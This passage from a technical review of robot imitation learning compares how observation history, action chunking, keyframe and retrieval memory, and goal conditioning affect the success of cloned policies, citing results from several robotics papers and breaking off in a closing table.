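Lengthening the history from five steps to ten lowered the held-out error again, but success fell by 3.4 points in one pair of policies and 1.6 in the other. The drop is slight, and ten steps were still no worse than one. The comparison used only one data size, so we can't tell whether more demonstrations would remove the drop.

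Yang and colleagues also took 50 policies trained with up to ten steps of history and shortened the history only at test time. All 50 did worse with one or two steps. At the same model and data size as in the table, policies trained on ten steps and tested on one succeeded in 27.9% of runs, compared with 47.2% for policies trained on one step. The tasks evidently did not require the longer history, but the policies had learned to depend on it. Their training had included predictions from every history length between one and ten, so training on short histories does not by itself guarantee that a policy can work without a long one. Agarwal and colleagues' schedule gives more weight to short histories early in training, which might better prevent this dependence.

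This affects how we should interpret the same paper's memory result. In a task where the robot sorts three blocks through a fixed series of swaps, success rose from 28% with about 8 seconds of history to 95% with 146 seconds. These two figures and the three others in the comparison all come from one policy trained on the longest history. A policy trained on 8 seconds might have done better than 28%, although the task requires the robot to know which swap comes next.

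*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of diffusion policies on three simulated memory tasks into memory errors and control errors. In one task, the robot had to lift a bar level by finding its balance point on a first attempt. Memory errors made up 88% of the failures for policies that saw two frames, but all the failures were control errors for policies with a longer history of regularly sampled frames. In another task, the robot had to open the drawer in which another robot had hidden a cube. There, the longer history reduced memory errors from 71% of failures to 50%, and the policy with that history often reached for the right drawer but just missed the handle. In the third task, which was to drop exactly five cubes into a bowl, all the failures were memory errors with or without the longer history.

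Dashora and colleagues found that a policy given every past frame never succeeded. In a separate toy problem, the policy saw its goal once, at a random moment, and had to reach it at step L. Success fell as L increased, and adding demonstrations seemed to stop helping before the problem was solved. This suggests that more data does not always make up for a longer history.

### What could explain the disagreement

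The nut task appears in all three of the main studies, which makes it the best place to compare them.

| | Past-token prediction | Context-length study | Gated Memory Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer | Mainly U-Net with cross-attention | Transformer |
| Image encoder | Trained on two frames, then frozen | Trained with the policy | Pre-trained |
| Longest history | 16 steps | 20 steps | 120 steps, with every eighth image |
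| Demonstrators | Six people | One person | One person or six people |
| Effect of plain history | Success fell from 79% to 17% | Loss only with less data | 120 steps worse than 16 or none |

Context length may explain much of the apparent conflict. On tasks that don't need memory, Agarwal and colleagues tested histories of up to 20 steps, while Gao and colleagues found harm at 120, so both results can be true. On tasks that do need memory, plain policies succeeded in both groups' experiments with histories of about 90 steps or more.

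The *network* is the explanation with the best experimental support, because Agarwal and colleagues changed it while keeping the task and the data fixed. Their transformer did badly with long contexts, and the other two groups also used transformers. But transformers handled the marshmallow and coloured-bin tasks with plain history, so the type of network can't be the only factor.

A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for Gao and colleagues' result. The full robomimic sets contain 200 demonstrations from one person or 300 from six. Unless Gao and colleagues used only part of these, they had at least as many demonstrations of the nut task as Agarwal and colleagues had at their largest setting, where the loss nearly disappeared. However, a history of 120 steps may need far more data than one of 20.

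The task also matters. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the hammer or tool tasks, which are longer than the nut task, and tool hanging also requires precision. Gao and colleagues say their gate is unnecessary when a task doesn't need high precision, which fits the finding that movements with room for error tolerate long histories.

Including the robot's own past positions may also be a reason a longer history hurts. On a real task with a cup and saucer, Gao and colleagues' plain long-history policy never succeeded until they removed past positions from its input and kept only the images. Agarwal and colleagues' policies also received past positions and often did well, so this input probably hurts only in some conditions, such as on a real robot whose movements are less exact.

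The effect of *action chunk length* is the hardest to judge. On the nut task, Torne and colleagues found that when a policy used past-token prediction and executed one action at a time, its success rate rose from 13% with two observations to 85% with 16. When the policy executed eight actions at a time, the rate was already 79% with two observations and no past-token prediction. A policy that executes several actions at a time therefore has less to gain from history and fewer chances to react to a misleading one. These results don't show how chunk length changes the harm from history without past-token prediction, because the one-action policies all used past-token prediction.

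A direct test, which none of the three studies included, would be to train the U-Net with cross-attention on the nut, hammer and tool tasks with histories of 16 and 120 steps, varying the amount of data and the chunk length.

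## How much of its past does a policy need to see?

A robot that has to put exactly two spoonfuls of sugar in a cup needs only one fact from its past, the number of spoonfuls it has already added. If its policy sees the last 20 seconds at 50 frames a second, it has to find that fact in 1,000 frames. Researchers have tried two ways to use less history. The policy can commit to a sequence of actions, so that it doesn't have to remember what it was in the middle of doing, or a separate mechanism can pick out the few past moments that matter.

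### Committing to several actions at once

A policy with action chunking predicts k actions from one observation, π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | oₜ), and executes them before taking another observation. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a method they named ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) to teach a pair of cheap robot arms delicate tasks such as fitting a battery into a remote control. Most tasks needed only 50 demonstrations of 8 to 14 seconds each.

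A policy that predicts a chunk of actions at once can reproduce a pause without remembering past observations. Suppose a person reaches for a handle, waits five steps and then pulls, and the image looks the same throughout the wait. The same image is followed by a wait five times and by a pull once, so a memoryless policy that chooses one action at a time pulls with probability 1/6 at each step. It waits 20 steps or more in 2.6% of runs. A chunk that starts during the approach can contain all five waits and the pull, so it reproduces the person's timing.

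This works only if the pause fits inside the chunk. If a chunk ends after three waits, the next one starts from an image that doesn't show how long the robot has been waiting. The policy then adds zero to five more waits, with each number equally likely, for a total of three to eight. That is still much better than a pause with no upper limit.

Predicting actions in chunks also helps a policy keep to one route. A policy that chooses a new action at every step may start to pass a tree on the left and then switch to the right, but one that predicts a chunk long enough to get past the tree chooses a side only once. And because the chunking policy never receives its past actions, it can't learn to copy them. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage over giving the policy its history.

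Longer chunks also mean fewer decisions. In a run of 400 steps, a policy with chunks of 100 makes four decisions instead of 400. Zhao and colleagues varied the chunk length on two simulated tasks, each with human and scripted demonstrations. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then dipped slightly at 200 and 400, where the robot makes few or no new observations before the run ends. Chunking also improved two older methods they tested.

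However, making fewer decisions doesn't fully explain why action chunking helps, because the robot can't correct an error until the chunk ends. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that long enough chunks guarantee stable behaviour if the *open-loop dynamics* are stable, meaning that a disturbance dies out while the robot carries out a fixed sequence of actions without using new observations.

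For example, an error of 1 cm that shrinks by 10% at each step is 0.12 cm after 20 steps, while one that grows by 10% reaches 6.7 cm. ACT's actions are target positions for the joints of its robot arms, and a fast controller in each motor pulls the joint towards its target, so those arms plausibly meet the condition, whereas a robot balancing a pole would not.

This may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues found that chunks helped even on tasks where the current observation predicted the person's actions well. Their finding means that pauses and hidden plans can't be the only reason to use chunks.

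### The cost in reaction time

ACT runs at 50 steps a second, so a robot that executes a chunk of 100 actions doesn't react to anything for two seconds. It may also jerk when a new chunk begins. To smooth the motion, Zhao and colleagues had the policy predict a new chunk at every step and averaged all the predictions for the current step. But averaging fails if the predictions follow different routes.

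Liu, Ibn Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, analysed the trade-off by comparing two policies that receive the same number of past observations. One executes h actions before looking again, and the other executes h + d. At the last action of its chunk, the policy with shorter chunks has seen more recent observations, while the other has information from further back. Let Δ be the expected error of the policy with longer chunks minus that of the policy with shorter ones. In simplified notation, their result is

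α_recent − ε_old(1 − q_old) ≤ Δ ≤ ε_recent(1 − q_recent) − α_old

α_recent and α_old are the improvements from having the recent and the older observations. Each ε is the most that a policy can lose by guessing the missing observations wrongly, and each q is close to 1 if those observations are easy to guess. If the result of every action is certain and the policy has learned to predict it, q_recent is 1. Δ is then at most −α_old, so longer chunks do better whenever the older observations matter. If the older observations hardly matter, ε_old is near zero and Δ is at least about α_recent, so shorter chunks do better.

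In a simulation with 11 positions in a row, the expert moved forward one position at a time but paused for several steps in the middle. When every move succeeded, policies that executed ten actions at a time reproduced the expert's pauses exactly. When 20% of moves failed at random, executing five actions at a time worked best, and when 40% failed, executing one at a time worked best.

Bidirectional Decoding tries to combine the benefits of both without retraining the policy. At every step, the policy samples a batch of chunks, usually 16, and executes only the first action of the one that scores best on two criteria:

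- It should be close to the plan chosen at the previous step. The method adds up the distances between the two plans where they overlap and gives later actions less weight.
- It should resemble the chunks of a well-trained policy and differ from those of an early, poorly trained copy. This helps to avoid prolonging a bad plan.

The previous plan serves as a very short memory that the policy never had to learn to use. On seven simulated tasks, the method raised the success of diffusion policies by 32% relative to executing the first action of a random chunk. It also helped another type of policy on Push-T, the block-pushing task, in a test where Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions. The table shows success rates in per cent.

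| How the policy acts | No noise | Noise level 1.0 | Noise level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes a chunk before looking again | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| The same, with Bidirectional Decoding | 66.1 | 31.4 | 16.0 |
| Predicts a new chunk at every step | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| The same, with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Bidirectional Decoding reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. Without noise, executing the chunk still beat taking a new observation at every step by almost 12 points. Sampling 16 chunks also doubled the computing time per decision, from 13 to 26 milliseconds. But when a real robot had to pick up a moving cup, the method succeeded about twice as often as the alternatives, in 20 trials each.

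### Long chunks make history safer

The nut-task experiments left open how chunk length affects the harm from a plain history. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. A simulated robot had to enter the code 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions changed in every run. The last digit entered doesn't determine the next one, so the policy had to keep track of its progress. The policy received the current frame and past frames at one-second intervals.

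One experiment compared policies trained to predict chunks of 50 actions with policies trained to predict chunks of ten. A classifier was then trained to predict, from each policy's internal features, how many buttons the robot had pressed. It did well on held-out demonstrations for both kinds of policy. On the policies' own rollouts, its error was 7.2 times as high as on the demonstrations with the short chunks, and 2.9 times as high with the long ones.

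Policies trained on short chunks also entered the code much less accurately, unless they received the number of presses directly. Those trained to predict 50 actions did better even when they executed only ten of them. So part of the benefit comes from what a policy has to learn in order to predict far ahead, independent of how often it receives new observations.

### Most histories never appear in the demonstrations

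Even with long chunks, the classifier's error nearly tripled on rollouts. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor *coverage*. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each step could go in two noticeably different ways, 20 steps would allow more than a million histories. A few hundred demonstrations would contain almost none of them. A robot that misses a grasp and tries again soon has a history unlike any in the data, even if the current image is familiar.

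To test whether a better training objective could solve this, they also trained the policy to predict the true number of buttons pressed so far. Its predictions improved on held-out demonstrations, but on rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven possibilities. The share of digits the robot entered correctly fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

The result shows that a policy can learn the right quantity in a way that works only on the expert's histories. It does not rule out other training objectives, because only one was tested, on one task. A separate test supports the coverage explanation more directly. On a task with real mugs, the policy with plain history first got worse as demonstrations were added, then caught up with the paper's own method once there were enough. That task had 900 demonstrations, compared with 200 for the main experiment.

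### Letting another model pick the frames

Their method, BPP (Big Picture Policies), replaces the regular past frames with a few *keyframes*, moments when something relevant happened, so a run with two missed grasps gives the policy nearly the same input as a run with none. These keyframes are part of the policy's input, unlike Wen and colleagues' changepoints, which only affected how training examples were weighted.

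1. A researcher writes a yes-or-no question for the task, such as whether the hand has just picked up a mug.
2. Once a second, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, compares the current wrist-camera image with the previous one and answers it. On the real robot, this was Gemini 3 Pro.
3. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system stores that frame as a keyframe. Further yeses in a row add nothing.
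4. The policy receives the current observation and all the keyframes so far, and predicts a chunk of 50 actions.

The model takes three to five seconds to respond. During training, the researchers therefore hid each keyframe until three seconds after the event, so the policy learned to act with the delay.

They tested four tasks on a real two-armed robot: searching six drawers for keys, moving two handfuls of marshmallows and pressing a button, swapping the mug in a coffee machine, and sorting three stacked puzzle pieces before rebuilding the stack. The table gives success rates in per cent, except for the puzzle, where it gives the average share of the task completed.

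| What the policy receives | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug swap | Stacking puzzle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 11.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Regular past frames | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| Regular past frames, with past-token prediction | 0.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Keyframes (BPP) | 33.3 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

The paper reports a 70% relative gain over the best alternative, a difference of about 22 percentage points. On the puzzle, BPP and past-token prediction each completed only two of 18 runs. The policy with plain history did worse than the one with no history on two tasks. In the marshmallow task, the plain-history policy sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and opened it, as if replaying a demonstration.

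The policies with regular past frames received only four or five, so the choice of images, rather than their number, explains the difference. However, those frames covered 25 seconds of the drawer search and 40 seconds of the puzzle, while runs of these tasks can take up to 90 seconds. Sobol Mark and colleagues say they chose windows long enough for the task, but BPP can keep an event for the whole run.

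Past-token prediction helped where past movements reveal the state of the task. In the mug task, predicting earlier movements requires information about which mug the robot has already moved. In the drawer search, however, the arm pulls away the same way whether the drawer was empty or the robot failed to grasp the keys, so the movement doesn't show which of the two happened.

### Doing the selection during training

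Other systems leave the memory to a high-level model that gives instructions to a lower-level policy. Dashora and colleagues describe two such systems. MemER (2025) keeps selected past images and uses them to choose the next subtask, while MEM (2026) keeps a record of past events in words. Sobol Mark and colleagues object that MemER's lower-level policy has no memory of its own, so it can't do a subtask that itself requires memory. If the instruction were "stir three times", the policy would have no record of how many times it had already stirred.

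These systems and BPP all need a large model while the robot is working. *Workspace Models* (Dashora et al.) uses large models only to label the training data.

1. A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about recorded frames, such as whether the gripper is above the bowl. When several positive answers occur close together, the middle one marks the event.
2. A second model points to the relevant object in each event frame, and in most tasks also to the objects that matter at the present moment. The small image patches at those points form the *salient set*.
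3. A transformer turns all the frames so far into one vector. A decoder has to reconstruct the salient set from that vector, which forces the vector to retain it.
4. The researchers freeze the transformer and train a diffusion policy on the last few vectors and the robot's own positions.

This policy averaged 91.5% success across three simulated tasks and one real one, compared with 66.8% for Dashora and colleagues' own version of a keyframe policy. The real task was to divide two or four cubes equally between two boxes too tall for the camera to see into. Replanning took 49 milliseconds, compared with 41 for a policy with two frames and 200 for the keyframe policy.

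The keyframe policy usually retained the right information. On two of the simulated tasks, all its failures were control errors, such as missing a handle. Dashora and colleagues suspect the policy became too sensitive to the exact timing of each keyframe. It made mistakes even with perfectly timed keyframes in both training and testing. Small random shifts in keyframe timing during training improved it, but large shifts made it worse. The vector changes more smoothly over time, which may make it easier to use.

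Part of the advantage may not come from memory. The salient set usually includes objects in the current frame, so the training also teaches the policy where to look in that frame, which the keyframe policy was not taught. Separating the two effects would require giving both policies the same labels for the current frame.

Success also depends on what the vector has to reconstruct. On the three simulated tasks, success averaged 94% with image patches as the target, 84% with only the objects' coordinates, and 64% with an average over the whole image. With the whole-image average, success was 0% on the task of dropping five cubes into a bowl. The cubes appeared in random places, and averaging probably blurred the details needed to grasp them.

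### Storing everything and retrieving a little

*HALO* keeps a record of the whole run and chooses what to use at each decision. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, store encoded observations and actions every eight steps, for runs of up to eight minutes. The policy compares its current situation with every stored entry i to get a score sᵢ, then keeps only the eight highest. From these it computes

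c = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the content of entry i, and both sums run over the eight selected entries. Ordinary attention applies the same formula to all entries, so many irrelevant ones can each add a little noise.

The actions in the demonstrations may not be enough to teach the policy which entries to select. It therefore also learns to answer questions about the run, such as how many loaves of bread were visible in a certain frame. A language model writes question-and-answer pairs from descriptions of the recordings, and another removes about a fifth as wrong or irrelevant, which leaves 20,000 to 30,000 pairs per task. The training loss is

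L = L_actions + λ · L_questions

Both parts use the same retrieval mechanism, so learning to find an answer should also help the policy find what it needs to act. The robot doesn't answer questions while it works.

The four simulated tasks each require the robot to remember something different: where an object was, which container it came from, how many items it has put away, or when it started heating a stove. Shah and colleagues provided 50 demonstrations of each task and tested each policy 50 times per task. The table shows success rates in per cent.

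| What the policy uses from the past | Location | Container | Count | Time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with ordinary attention | 26 | 23 | 12 | 27 | 22 |
| Coordinates of objects | 39 | 11 | 27 | 4 | 20 |
| Summaries in words | 36 | 13 | 21 | 0 | 18 |
| Features chosen by hand-written rules | 68 | 15 | 21 | 13 | 29 |
| One compressed summary vector | 53 | 25 | 17 | 40 | 34 |
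| History with similar neighbours merged | 29 | 24 | 25 | 38 | 29 |
| Eight entries, no question training | 42 | 29 | 17 | 37 | 31 |
| HALO | 64 | 32 | 26 | 40 | 41 |

No type of memory was best on every task. Object coordinates worked well for counting but were nearly useless for timing the stove. Hand-written rules did well when the policy needed to know where an object had been. A compressed vector matched HALO on timing but not on the other tasks. With 50 runs per task, chance can shift a score by several points, so the small gaps in a column don't establish a ranking.

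Retrieving only eight entries added nine points to the average, and the questions added ten. On five tasks with real robots, HALO averaged 55% success, compared with 36% for ordinary attention. The questions helped only if the policy kept answering them while it learned to act. On the location task, success was 64% with joint training but 44%, about the same as without questions, when the policy learned from the questions first and the actions afterwards.

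The best number of entries is less certain. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 40% with four entries, 52% with eight, 48% with 12, 33% with 16 and 44% with 24. The rise from 16 to 24 entries suggests that some of these differences are noise. Shah and colleagues propose letting the number vary with the decision.

### When the selection is wrong

All these methods assume that most of the past is irrelevant and that something can identify the rest. This is reasonable for a task with a few clear events, but it can be fragile when the policy has to count them. If a task has five events and a detector catches each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it catches all five in only 77% of runs. BPP's detector can also merge two events if it never returns "no" between them, or miss an event that begins and ends between two queries. When Dashora and colleagues ran their own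 detector on every frame of the cube-dividing task, its answers switched back and forth enough that BPP's rule would have produced a varying number of keyframes.

False alarms are harmful too. In the marshmallow task, the model sometimes counted an empty-handed release as a successful one, and the robot pressed the button too early. The wording of the question probably contributed, because the correct answer was defined as yes if the gripper was open above the bowl and had been closed before, even if it had been empty.

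A wrong keyframe remains in BPP's input for the rest of the run. HALO can recover more easily from selecting the wrong entry because it keeps the whole record and selects again at the next decision. But searching the record takes longer as it grows.

Sobol Mark and colleagues estimated how much detection errors lowered success on the mug task. The first frame of a run shows which mug started in the machine, so they supplied that frame instead of the detected keyframes. Success rose from 60% to 70%. Some of the earlier failures occurred because the keyframe arrived too late when the robot had to decide soon after picking up a mug. Most of BPP's failures across the four tasks had other causes, such as dropping the keys inside a drawer, which never happened in the demonstrations.

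Even correctly selected past observations can lack what the robot needs for fine control. Keyframes seconds apart can show that a cup has moved but not how fast it is moving now. In the dense-traffic driving test, recent images revealed the car's own speed, which a few old keyframes could not have done. HALO therefore has separate attention layers for nearby entries, and the workspace policy receives several recent vectors. Besides its keyframes, BPP's policy receives only the current frame and the robot's joint positions, which suits slow tasks with stationary objects better than catching something in motion.

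## When does giving the policy a goal remove the ambiguity in demonstrations?

Past observations sometimes help a policy only because they reveal what the expert was trying to do. Giving the policy the goal provides that information directly, and removes the ambiguity completely if experts with the same goal act alike in the same state.

### What a policy learns without the goal

Suppose the expert acts on the state s and a goal g, but the policy receives only s. With enough data and a flexible enough network, behavioural cloning then learns

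π(a | s) = Σ_g p(g | s) · π*(a | s, g)

where p(g | s) is the share of recorded decisions in state s that the expert made with goal g in mind. The policy blends the actions of experts who wanted different things.

Suppose half the drivers at a T-junction with a hedge straight ahead turn the wheel 30° left and half turn it 30° right. A policy trained on squared error outputs the average, 0°, and drives into the hedge. This is because steering at 0° gives a squared error of 30² = 900 on every recording, while always turning left gives no error on half the recordings and 60² = 3,600 on the rest, for a higher average of 1,800.

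A policy whose output can have two peaks turns left or right with equal probability, which is better than steering between the two roads, but it may choose differently at the next image. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) quotes an early report of this problem from the developer of ALVINN, whose vehicle could waver between the two branches of a fork. The wavering should stop once the car has turned far enough, because most recorded drivers who were facing the left-hand road wanted to go left. History may stop it sooner by showing which way the car has begun to turn. But neither effect makes the car take the road its passenger wants.

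If the policy receives the command "left" with the image, only the drivers who turned left affect its prediction, and the best output under either loss is 30° left.

We can also work out how much a goal could help. For a single number such as a steering angle,

Var(a | s) = E[Var(a | s, g)] + Var(E[a | s, g])

The left side is the lowest squared error a policy can achieve in state s without the goal. On the right, the first term is the spread among drivers with the same goal, and the second is the spread between the average actions for different goals. Knowing the goal removes the second term. If the steering angles of drivers turning the same way have a standard deviation of 3°, the error at the junction falls from 909 to 9. On a straight road, drivers steer alike wherever they are going, so knowing the goal makes almost no difference.

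### Turn commands for a car

Codevilla and colleagues describe the driver's action as a = E(o, h), where h stands for everything in the driver's head that the camera doesn't record. A command c conveys the part of h that matters at a junction. Training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ), aᵢ)

where F is the network and ℓ adds the squared errors in steering and acceleration, with a weight on the latter.

A person drove for two hours in one of the CARLA simulator's towns and pressed a button to record each command once the intended turn was clear. In testing, a route planner supplied the commands. All the networks received the current image and the car's speed but no earlier images. The researchers tried two ways of adding the command. In the first, the command was an extra input, which the network might learn to ignore. In the second, it selected one of four output branches, each trained on driving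 with its own command. The branches shared the layers that process the image.

Each network attempted 50 routes in the training town and 50 in a new town, with the start and destination at least 1 km apart. An infraction is a collision or a departure from the lane.

| Extra input | Success, training town | Success, new town | Km per infraction, training town | Km per infraction, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
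| None | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Arrow pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Command selects a branch | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |

Much of the result in the first row comes from the test itself, because a network that doesn't know the destination can reach it only by luck, however well it drives. In the training town, this network drove furthest between infractions, which Codevilla and colleagues attribute to its freedom to take the simplest route at each junction. The results are therefore strong evidence that commands let somebody direct a cloned driver, but they don't show how much the ambiguity harms the driving itself.

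The arrow gave the exact direction of the destination at every step, in both training and testing, but barely helped. A destination ahead and to the left may require a right turn first, depending on streets that the camera can't see. Two drivers with the same image and arrow may then turn different ways, so the demonstrations still contain different actions for the same input. The network also tended to leave the road and cut across toward its destination. The policy benefits more from being given the next turn than from being given the destination.

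Commands don't fix distribution shift either. About 12 minutes of the training data contained steering noise that the driver had to recover from. When the branched network was trained without those minutes, it still received every command, but its success rate fell to 56% in the training town and 22% in the new one.

Codevilla and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with a one-fifth-scale truck on a residential route with 14 intersections. Over three runs, the branched network missed no turns and needed 0.67 interventions per run, while the network that took the command as an input missed 11.1% of turns and needed 2.33 interventions per run. They did not test the truck without commands.

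A drawback of separate branches is that what the left-turn branch learns does not directly improve the right-turn branch. *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning* (Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed, 2024) connects the branches so that the network can learn how they relate, and reports a higher success rate in unfamiliar environments.

### Filling in the goal afterwards

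Recording commands takes effort, and most existing data has none. *Hindsight relabelling* takes the goal from the recording itself. For each recorded action, it treats the state h steps later as the goal, and training maximises

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₜ₊ₕ)

over many times t and gaps h. The recording shows that these actions led from sₜ to sₜ₊ₕ, so it is a demonstration of how to get there, whatever the person had in mind. Someone who reaches for a cup and knocks it over has demonstrated how to knock over a cup.

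A recording with T states contains T(T − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair can be a training example with the later state as the goal. A recording with 50 states gives 1,225 examples and up to 49 different goals, without any labels. The examples overlap heavily, so they provide far less information than 1,225 separate demonstrations. The method also assumes that the recorded actions were a good way to reach the later state, which is not always true.

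At the T-junction, an image from a few seconds later shows either the left-hand or the right-hand road, so relabelling separates the two groups of drivers without anyone pressing a button. But to direct the car afterwards, we need a picture of the road we want it to take.

### Learning from play

In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) applied relabelling to recordings of people doing whatever they liked with a simulated robot arm. People used virtual-reality controls to move the arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. Nobody assigned tasks, labelled the recordings or reset the scene. For training, the researchers cut random short windows from the recordings and used the last observation in each window as the goal.

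A goal still leaves some ambiguity, because there may be several ways to reach it. Lynch and colleagues give the example of a ball that a person can place, toss or bounce into a cup. If z stands for the way the person chose, the policy again learns a mixture:

π(a | s, g) = Σ_z p(z | s, g) · π(a | s, g, z)

The recordings don't contain z, so their second method, Play-LMP, learns a substitute for it, called a *latent plan*.

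1. One encoder reads the whole window and summarises it as a short list of numbers z.
2. Another encoder receives only the first state and the goal, and predicts which values of z are likely.
3. The policy reproduces the recorded actions from the current state, the goal and z.

The loss is L = L_actions + β · KL. The KL term measures how much the two encoders' distributions over z differ, and β sets its weight. The first encoder can't be used while the robot is running, because it needs to see how the window ends. The policy therefore draws a plan from the second encoder and keeps it for 32 steps, about a second, before drawing another. This commits it briefly to one way of acting, much as an action chunk does. *DreamFormer* (2026), a paper on robots that follow written instructions, still describes the many routes between a state and a goal as an obstacle to learning from play.

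Lynch and colleagues tested 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer or putting the block on a shelf. For comparison, they collected 100 ordinary demonstrations of each task, 90 minutes in all, and cloned a separate policy for each task. They report these average success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Training data | Exact positions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clone for each task | Demonstrations | 70.3 | 66.5 ± 12.1 |
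| One clone that receives the task's identity | Demonstrations | 66.2 | – |
| Clone that receives a goal | Play | 77.9 | 58.7 ± 11.6 |
| Clone that receives a goal and a latent plan | Play | 85.5 | 69.4 ± 10.8 |

With exact positions, the goal-conditioned policies did better than the separate clones of demonstrations, and latent plans added nearly eight points. The results with images are much less clear, because the goal-conditioned policy without latent plans scored below the clones and the ranges of all three methods overlap.

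The policies also learned from different amounts of data. The play recordings lasted up to three hours for the policies given exact positions and about seven for those given images. The amount of data can't fully explain the results, because the policy with exact positions and latent plans still succeeded 71.8% of the time when trained on 30 minutes of play, slightly more often than the separate clones did with 90 minutes of demonstrations. The comparison includes no policy trained on play without a goal, so it shows that the whole approach works but not how much of the success comes from the goal.

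### Why varied data teaches recovery

A person who drops a block during a demonstration usually has to start again, and the researcher deletes the failed attempt. In play, the person picks the block up and the recording continues. After relabelling, the moments after the drop become an example of how to get from "block on the floor of the drawer" to "block in the gripper". The policy can use that example in any task that involves holding the block, including tasks nobody had in mind during the recording.

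Lynch and colleagues measured this variety by dividing the possible positions of the block, door, drawer and buttons into bins and counting how many bins each dataset reached. In the same amount of time, play reached 4.2 times as many bins as the demonstrations of all 18 tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random movements. Wider coverage should lower C in the earlier bound TCuε, where C is the ratio of how often the policy visits a state to how often the expert does.

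They then moved the gripper by up to 40 cm before each run. The success of policies cloned from demonstrations fell quickly as the displacement grew, while the policies trained on play were more robust. In one run, the robot failed twice to close the sliding door and succeeded on its third attempt. In another, it knocked over the block it was supposed to grasp, then picked it up. The researchers did not see such retries in policies trained only on demonstrations, but they did not count how often retries happened.

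Much of this benefit comes from the data, but the goal makes the data usable. Without a goal, a policy trained on play would learn a mixture of everything people did at the desk, and in a given state it might open the drawer, close the door or push a button.

Broad data also tends to contain clumsy actions. JackYFL (2026), in *CS285 DRL Notes-Lecture 3 Imitation Learning Models and Data*, summarises the approach Sergey Levine teaches at Berkeley, which is to train on broad data first and then on a smaller set of good demonstrations of the task. The broad data gives the policy experience of many situations, and the good demonstrations make its behaviour more consistent.

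### Twenty demonstrations, or none

Relabelling can also get more out of a small number of ordinary demonstrations. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) used only 20 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks: moving a point through four connected rooms, pushing a block, picking up and placing a block, and stacking two blocks. Each demonstration had a different goal, and the evaluation measured the share of all feasible goals the policy could reach.

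Relabelling raised the final performance of plain cloning on every task. In the four-rooms task, the policy trained without relabelling could not reach many places that the demonstrations had passed through on the way to somewhere else, presumably because those places had never appeared as goals.

Ding and colleagues assume that the demonstrator always takes close to the fastest route. If so, each part of the route is also close to the fastest way between its own two ends. They also tested an erratic demonstrator, replacing between 10% and 50% of its actions with random ones, depending on the task, and adding noise to the rest on three of the four tasks. Adding cloning to *hindsight experience replay*, a trial-and-error method that relabels the learner's own attempts, then barely improved on that method alone. A goal-conditioned version of GAIL did much better. Ding and colleagues suggest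 that this is because it can reward any movement in roughly the right direction, without requiring the demonstrator's exact action.

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) does without demonstrations entirely. Its method, GCSL (goal-conditioned supervised learning), repeats a simple cycle:

1. Choose a goal and let the current policy try to reach it.
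2. Relabel the run with the states it actually reached.
3. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train the policy to imitate them.

The first 10,000 steps are random actions. After that, the policy learns from its own attempts, including the failed ones. It is trained to maximise the probability of being at the goal when time runs out, with no bonus for arriving early. Ghosh and colleagues therefore don't need to assume that the recorded routes are fast.

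Their main guarantee assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that every action has some chance of occurring in the data. If the learned policy's action probabilities are within ε of those that best fit the relabelled data, for every state, goal and remaining time, its success rate is less than εT below the best possible. With T = 50 and ε = 0.001, the loss is under five percentage points. A small ε is demanding here because it limits the largest error anywhere, whereas the ε in the cloning bounds is an average over states that the expert visits.

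Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks against two established reinforcement-learning methods, one of which also used relabelling. GCSL got much closer to the goal when pushing a block and when turning a valve with a three-fingered hand, and slightly closer when landing a spacecraft. PPO, one of the other methods, did slightly better at opening a door. On the tasks they examined, GCSL learned more slowly or less well if they either collected all the data with random actions or relabelled only with states at most three steps ahead. The policy evidently benefits from distant goals and from data that improve as the policy improves.

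GCSL shows that relabelled runs are useful training data even when no expert produced them. Its main experiments use no human demonstrations, so it does not show that a goal resolves the ambiguity in them.

### Which missing information a goal supplies

People's actions depend on the past for several reasons, and a goal deals fully with only one of them.

| What the expert uses | Does a goal supply it? | Example |
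|---|---|---|
| An intention | Yes, if the goal specifies the choice | Which way to turn at the junction |
| The stage of the task | Only if the goal names it | "Add the second spoonful", but not "add two spoonfuls" |
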